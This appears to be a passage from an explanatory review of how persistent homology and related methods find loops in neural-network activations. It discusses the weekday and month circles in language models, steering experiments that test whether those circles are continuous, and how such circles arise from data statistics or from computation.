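| Two intersecting spheres | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Klein bottle | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Torus | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| S-shaped sheet | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Swiss roll | 0, 0 | 11, 1 |

Two intersecting spheres have three voids because they enclose three regions: one inside both spheres and one inside each sphere alone. For the two separate spheres, the records list 796 and 802 points, with none in common.

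The records include holes found at any scale, so a few extra ones need not be errors in the algebra. But the Swiss roll has no holes, and its 12 records cover 1,121 of 2,000 points, possibly because the neighbour graph joined adjacent layers of the roll. If so, the recorded holes are real features of the compressed graph but not of the sheet.

The neighbour graph can also hide real loops. One of the image collections contains 20 objects, each photographed from 72 angles, so we might expect 20 loops. CHARM recorded 15 loops and 22 voids. With 50 neighbours, each photograph in an evenly spaced ring of 72 would connect to the 25 on either side. These connections would reach more than a third of the way round in each direction, so triangles would fill the ring. Real photographs are not evenly spaced, but a setting this large makes such loops easy to lose.

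Li also compared the layouts with those of t-SNE, UMAP, PCA and Isomap, a method that preserves distances along the neighbour graph. On the real data, CHARM came first or second on all 15 quality measures. On the artificial data, it came first on two, while PCA came first on eight.

Four of the measures compare persistence diagrams, and of the methods compared, only CHARM has a final correction that directly improves these diagrams. Even so, its lead on real data was small. On one measure of loop mismatch, it scored 0.753, against 0.770 for UMAP, the next best. Li used a single random seed and developed the method on all 22 data sets, so the results may be optimistic. The comparison also did not include TopoAE++ or any other method designed to preserve holes.

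### Have these methods been used on network activations?

TopoAE++, CHARM and the method of Vandaele and colleagues were not tested on activation vectors. Skoltech's announcement of RTD-AE mentions biomedical, financial and weather data but not activations. Circular coordinates could be applied to activations unchanged, since they require only a loop that persistent homology has found.

The closest case to activations in Li's tests is a set of 2,000 word vectors from Google News. A program learned these vectors from text, but each word has one fixed vector, whereas an activation vector depends on the whole input. CHARM recorded 435 loops in this set, covering 771 of the words. With so many loops among so few points, most are probably accidental gaps. The records alone do not show which loops, if any, reflect the meanings of the words.

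## What do loops found in neural networks mean?

To find out what a loop represents, researchers have to check which inputs lie on it and whether moving an activation vector around it changes what the network does. They have done most of this work on the circle formed by the days of the week.

### How Engels and colleagues found the circles

Engels and colleagues searched for shapes of any kind in GPT-2 and in another language model, Mistral 7B.

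1. They took an SAE for one layer and grouped features that pointed in similar directions. For GPT-2 they made 1,000 groups.
2. For each group, they passed many activation vectors through the SAE, set the weights of all other features to zero, and rebuilt each vector from what was left. They skipped vectors for which no feature in the group was active.
3. They applied PCA to the rebuilt vectors and looked through the plots for circles and other shapes.

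They expected circles to show up this way because SAE training penalises using many features at once. If only two or three features covered a circle, the SAE would often need several of them together. It does better by learning many features, each for one stretch of the circle. Neighbouring features then have similar directions and end up in the same group.

In layer 7 of GPT-2, one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and another showed the months. Mistral 7B had both circles too. A linear projection was enough to show them because the second step had already removed most of the unrelated variation. Without such a step, other differences can hide a ring, as differences in clock time would have done on a flat PCA map of Llama-3.1-8B.

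The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the group's features responded, and points with stronger responses lay further from the centre of the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest the whole shape is closer to a cone than a ring.

They also describe the years of the 20th century in GPT-2 as a circle, but a century does not wrap around. Modell and colleagues found an open curve for the same years in the same model, so a plot that looks round does not establish that a curve closes.

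Engels and colleagues also tried scoring the groups automatically. Their first score measures how much one coordinate of a flat plot reveals about the other:

S = min I(a; b)

Here I is the mutual information between the coordinates a and b, and the minimum is over all rotations of the axes. On a circle, knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible vertical ones, and rotating the axes doesn't change this. In a round, bell-shaped cloud, the coordinates are independent and S is zero. The second score is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band. A large share suggests that the group merely combines features that are rarely active together.

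The groups for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 by both scores. Engels and colleagues do not know why they found so few other shapes they could interpret. There may be few to find, or the others may need more than two dimensions.

### An automatic search that missed the weekdays

Looking through plots for 1,000 clusters is slow, and some loops may not look round in any plot. In *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology*, Siddharth Setlur tried to replace the visual check. He divided the features of an existing GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters, rebuilt vectors from each cluster using a sample of one million tokens, and kept the first 20 principal components. He then ran persistent homology and gave each cluster two "ring scores", which are high when one loop stands out. One score compares the loop's persistence with the size of the point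 cloud, and the other is based on the loop's death divided by its birth.

The search did not recover the weekday circle. One of the top clusters had p-values of 0.005 and 0.045 on the two scores, but the tokens that activated it most were mainly the beginnings of texts, such as "Evaluation of" and "EUROPEAN J". A cluster related to dates mixed commas in dates with numbers in legal citations.

The p-values are also weaker evidence than they appear. A p-value should show how often a score this high would occur if there were no real loop. Setlur instead compared each cluster's score with the scores of all the clusters. About 5 per cent of clusters, or 50 in 1,000, will therefore have a p-value below 0.05 on each score, whatever the data contain. A proper comparison needs data without loops, such as random clouds with the same number of points and the same variance along each component. Gardner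 and colleagues did something similar for the torus in rats' brains by shifting each cell's activity in time.

Setlur suggests that he may have sampled too few tokens, or that his SAE may have been unsuitable, since Engels and colleagues trained their own. But they did so only for Mistral 7B. For GPT-2 they used existing SAEs, as he did, so the small sample is the more likely explanation. None of his clusters grouped the names of the days, so he never tested whether persistent homology would detect the circle they form.

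Even with the right cluster, the cone shape could make the loop hard to detect. A loop around a cone can slide towards the tip, where it is smaller. If the weakest responses form a ring a tenth as wide as the ring formed by the strongest, the loop fills in at a tenth of the distance at which the wider ring alone would. If some responses lie at the tip, there is no lasting loop. Rescaling the vectors to remove differences in strength would help, but researchers searching for unknown shapes cannot assume that every shape is a cone.

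### Features that belong together but point apart

Both searches group features by direction. Bhalla and colleagues found that this can separate features that belong together. For example, three features pointing 120 degrees apart in the plane of a circle can together rebuild every point on it, but the cosine between any two is −0.5, so a program that groups similar directions would separate them.

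Bhalla and colleagues studied when this happens by training SAEs with 512 features on artificial mixtures of known shapes in 128 dimensions, varying how many features the SAE could use for each input. With about four, a small set of features often covered a whole shape. With fewer, the shape was split across unrelated groups of features, and with more, many redundant features responded to overlapping parts of it. The team calls this last pattern "dilution", and it matches the mix they found in a real language model.

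*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from Goodfire, where much of this research took place, gives the example of one SAE feature that responds to the cold end of a curve of temperatures and another that responds to extreme heat.

Bhalla and colleagues instead group features by when they are active. They record a 1 or a 0 for each feature on each input and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives a pattern of active features a probability proportional to

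exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

where sᵢ records whether feature i is active and hᵢ sets how often it is active on its own. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to occur together and negative if one tends to exclude the other. Features that jointly span a circle have positive couplings, while features that each cover a separate stretch have negative ones. Grouping by strong couplings of either sign can therefore catch both cases.

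On the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes, and the vectors rebuilt from them had the right topology. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method found both known and new shapes. Bhalla and colleagues still consider this kind of search unreliable, because many features respond to a mixture of things.

### Persistent homology on whole activation vectors

Setlur reduced each cloud to 20 dimensions before looking for loops. *HOLE* (December 2025) uses activation vectors at their full dimension but counts only connected pieces. This is equivalent to single-linkage clustering, a standard method that repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The aim of *HOLE* is to see where a network separates the classes it has learned.

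The main test used a vision transformer that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The researchers took 200 photographs, 20 from each class, and compared their activation vectors by angle. They measured how well each class held together with

H = (1/N) Σⱼ maxₖ |Tⱼ ∩ Cₖ|

where N is the number of photographs, Tⱼ is class j and Cₖ is piece k. In words, H is the share of photographs that fall in the main piece for their class. In the early and middle layers, H stayed near 0.05, the lowest value possible with these classes. It rose to 0.77 and 0.87 in the last two layers, while the number of pieces fell from about 199 to 33.

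The program uses the known classes to choose the joining distance that maximises 0.7P + 0.3H, where P is the share of photographs that belong to the majority class of their piece. Leaving every photograph on its own scores 0.715, because P is then 1, while merging them all into one piece scores 0.37. The fragmentation in early layers is therefore partly due to a scoring rule that favours small, pure pieces.

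The method can detect changes that barely affect accuracy. Storing the network's weights as 8-bit integers lowered its accuracy from 96 to 94 per cent, while H in the second-last layer fell from 0.71 to 0.61. The researchers left out loops because they had seen no case where loops helped explain a classifier. *HOLE* therefore supports using persistent homology on whole activation vectors, but provides no evidence about loops.

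### Does anything lie between the days?

A loop in a persistence diagram can come from a continuous ring or from seven tight clusters arranged in a circle, because the method bridges any gap shorter than the joining distance. The idealised ring of seven days has a loop that lasts from 0.868 to 1.950, and 1,000 points spaced evenly around the same circle have one from 0.006 to 1.73.

The birth distance gives the length of the widest gap in the loop. A late birth suggests separate clusters, but a random sample from a whole circle can also produce one. Setlur's 20 random points from a circle form a loop that lasts from 0.85 to 1.79, much like the loop for seven points. The connected pieces help to distinguish these cases. Seven clusters form seven pieces that all stay separate until about 0.87, while a random sample has gaps of many sizes, so most of its pieces merge earlier.

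If every input simply names a day, even a large sample cannot show whether a circle of days is continuous, because no activation should fall between two days. Engels and colleagues found nothing between adjacent days on their circles, so they tried phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In Mistral 7B, early times moved a day's activation towards the previous day and late times moved it towards the next. The researchers took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

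In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) used the network's answers to test continuity. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" At layer 28, near the output, they averaged the activation vectors for each correct answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then replaced the network's activation with 50 successive points on a path from one day to another.

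As the path followed the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on, whereas a straight path across the ring made probability jump between days that are not neighbours. The curved path also scored 0.34 on a measure where 0 means that the answer probabilities follow the network's usual pattern, compared with 0.93 for the straight path.

Wurgaft and colleagues also treated each set of answer probabilities as a point. They measured the distance between two sets p and q as

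d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

The probabilities also formed a ring. Distances along the two rings had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between activations. Seven days give only 21 pairs, so these correlations are based on little data. For the months, which give 66 pairs, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53.

As a further test, they chose a path along the ring of answers and searched for activations that would produce it. The paths they found followed the ring of activations better (R² = 0.77) than straight lines did (R² = 0.42).

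Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that these are simple tasks, in which the answer is itself a day or a month. They also used the known order of the days to fit the curve, which can't be done for an unfamiliar concept.

### Seven spokes

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues challenged the continuous interpretation. They fitted the same kind of curve but moved the activation at layer 2, which leaves most of the network to process the change. The output then moved in steps, staying almost constant near each day and changing quickly in between. On the questions Wurgaft and colleagues used, they got steps at layer 2 and a smooth change at layer 28. They argue that activations near the output translate almost directly into answer probabilities, so a smooth response there does not show that the network represents anything between two days.

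They also measured how much small changes at layer 2 affect layer 28. This sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small step along the ring had 3.7 times as much effect between days as at a day. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. When they combined all directions, the ratio fell to only 1.12 in Llama and 1.01 in GPT-2 XL.

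Gupta and colleagues then looked for inputs that might fill the gaps between days on the ring. Clock times shifted the days slightly around the ring, as Engels and colleagues had found, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted the days by about as much as clock times did.

They also tested whether the network uses the ring to predict the time, with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about one minute. Moving it the same distance off the ring, in a direction that separates early from late times, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

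Activations for sentences that were uncertain about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", also stayed near one day's spoke rather than in the gaps between spokes. As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring, ending 21 to 27 per cent closer to it. The pattern was clearest for days two or three apart, because the spokes of adjacent days are too close to separate cleanly.

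The evidence from natural text depends on a correction. In excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their average, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. If this scatter is bell-shaped, the points are about half as dense at the centre of the ring as on the ring. Persistent homology on the uncorrected points would probably find no hole.

To remove the effect of the surrounding words, Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days at the end of the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23 ring radii, leaving seven clusters with few points between them. The preceding words therefore mostly shift all seven days together and do not move a day around the ring.

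Gupta and colleagues do not claim that the ring is meaningless, and they state several limits. Low sensitivity may not reliably mark the regions that activations normally occupy. The network's scores for the names of the days explain much but not all of the sevenfold pattern. A different curve through the seven averages might behave differently. Weekdays may also be unusually likely to form separate clusters because there are only seven of them.

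On this evidence, the weekday ring is better described as seven states in a circular order than as a continuous circle. The smooth answers at layer 28 probably reflect how the last few layers turn activations into probabilities.

Gupta and colleagues point out that colour would be a fairer test of continuity. Bhalla and colleagues found that colours in Llama-3.1-8B lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around the bowl, and that moving between colours changes the network's answers smoothly. But smooth answers alone do not settle the question, for the reason Gupta and colleagues give. The bowl also shows that a network can contain a cyclic quantity without producing a hole. A complete bowl has no loop, because a path around its rim can slide to the bottom and shrink to a point.

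### Does the network calculate with the circle?

Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". They fitted a circle to the activations for the starting day, then replaced that day's position on the circle with another day's. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all the sentences, so only the position on the circle carried information about the day. In early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

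They repeated the experiment in Mistral 7B with the plane that their SAE search had found. At layer 8, the new answer outscored the old one by 2.01 on average, so the network uses this plane. The average was 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to these questions.

A circle alone is not enough for a network to answer questions about days. GPT-2 has circles for days and months, but it answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly, when guessing would get about 7 right.

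In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than starting at August and moving halfway around a circle of months.

Feucht and colleagues showed this by finding the few directions that carry the result around layer 18, then copying the part of the activation along those directions from one prompt to another. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months made the network answer February. Copying it from the question about August into an ordinary sum made the network answer 14, or sometimes 114. Copying from month questions into sums gave the expected number in over 60 per cent of cases and never produced a month. When the network answered a month question wrongly, the copied part still contained the correct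 sum in 63 per cent of tests, so many of the mistakes came from converting the sum to a month, not from the addition.

The timing is also evidence against a rotation. The calendar circle was present at the name of the month or day in the question, but it did not appear reliably at the end of the prompt, where the network forms its answer, until layers 22 to 25. The addition had already happened at layer 18.

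Other circles do take part in the addition. At layer 18, the network represents a sum n with pairs of coordinates proportional to

cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T)

for periods T of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods suit ordinary decimal numbers, not weeks or years. On the circle with period 10, for example, 4 and 14 land on the same point, although they stand for April and February. A researcher who found this loop in activations from questions about months could easily mistake it for the calendar.

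A group of 28 neurons at layer 18 performs most of this computation. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off all the other neurons of the same type in that layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

These results are consistent with those of Engels and colleagues, whose experiment shows that a network gets the starting day from that day's position on the circle. The experiment does not show how the network adds to that day, because any method of addition would give a new answer once the starting day changed. The claim that the circle is the unit of computation in these tasks is therefore too strong for Llama-3.1-8B.

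Feucht and colleagues studied only this model, and only questions that count forwards. They did not explain how the model converts 14 to February. They had to exaggerate the decimal circles tenfold to change the answers, which suggests that other parts of the activation also contribute to them.

### Circles inherited from text

A circle can form in a network that never does anything cyclic. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text, ignoring word order. They trained an autoencoder to compress each record into 1,000 numbers and rebuild it. The directions it learned for the twelve months formed a circle.

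PCA on the original records gave the same circle. January shares passages with February and December more often than with August, and the autoencoder reuses this pattern to save space. For example, it gives "Christmas" a direction similar to "December", so that the presence of one helps rebuild the other. This agrees with the proof by Karkada and colleagues for simple word vectors.

Whether the months form a circle depends on how many numbers the network has for each record. When Prieto and colleagues allowed more, the vectors for the months became perpendicular. Twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length are all equally far apart, so the loop disappears even though the text has not changed. Roman numerals still had an ordered structure at a record size where the months had lost theirs.

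Prieto and colleagues contrast this with a network trained on modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. In their data, every pair of numbers occurred together equally often, so the training examples contained no circle to copy. The network formed circles anyway, because it needed the sine and cosine of an angle to do the sums. Keeping only the sine and cosine directions left it 94 per cent accurate, while removing only them reduced its accuracy to 3 per cent.

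A loop can therefore come from patterns in the data or form because a calculation requires it. To tell these origins apart, a researcher can check whether word counts already predict the loop and whether the network fails without it. A loop can also have both origins, since a network may learn a circle from text and then use it to identify the day. Prieto and colleagues studied small networks and left open how to separate the two in a large language model.

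A loop can also form from a single prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 9 × 9 grid wrapped into a cylinder, then prompted a language model with the words along a long random walk over it. The model had never seen this arrangement in training, yet distances along a surface fitted to its activations had a correlation of 0.99 with the corresponding distances between its predictions.

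In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network to predict video frames of a car in a valley, with a wall at one end of the track and a goal near the other. The car's position is not cyclic, but the network's activations formed a closed curve because they were similar at the wall and the goal. The researchers attribute this similarity to the distinctive appearance of the two places. Someone who knew only that the curve was closed might have wrongly concluded that the track was circular.
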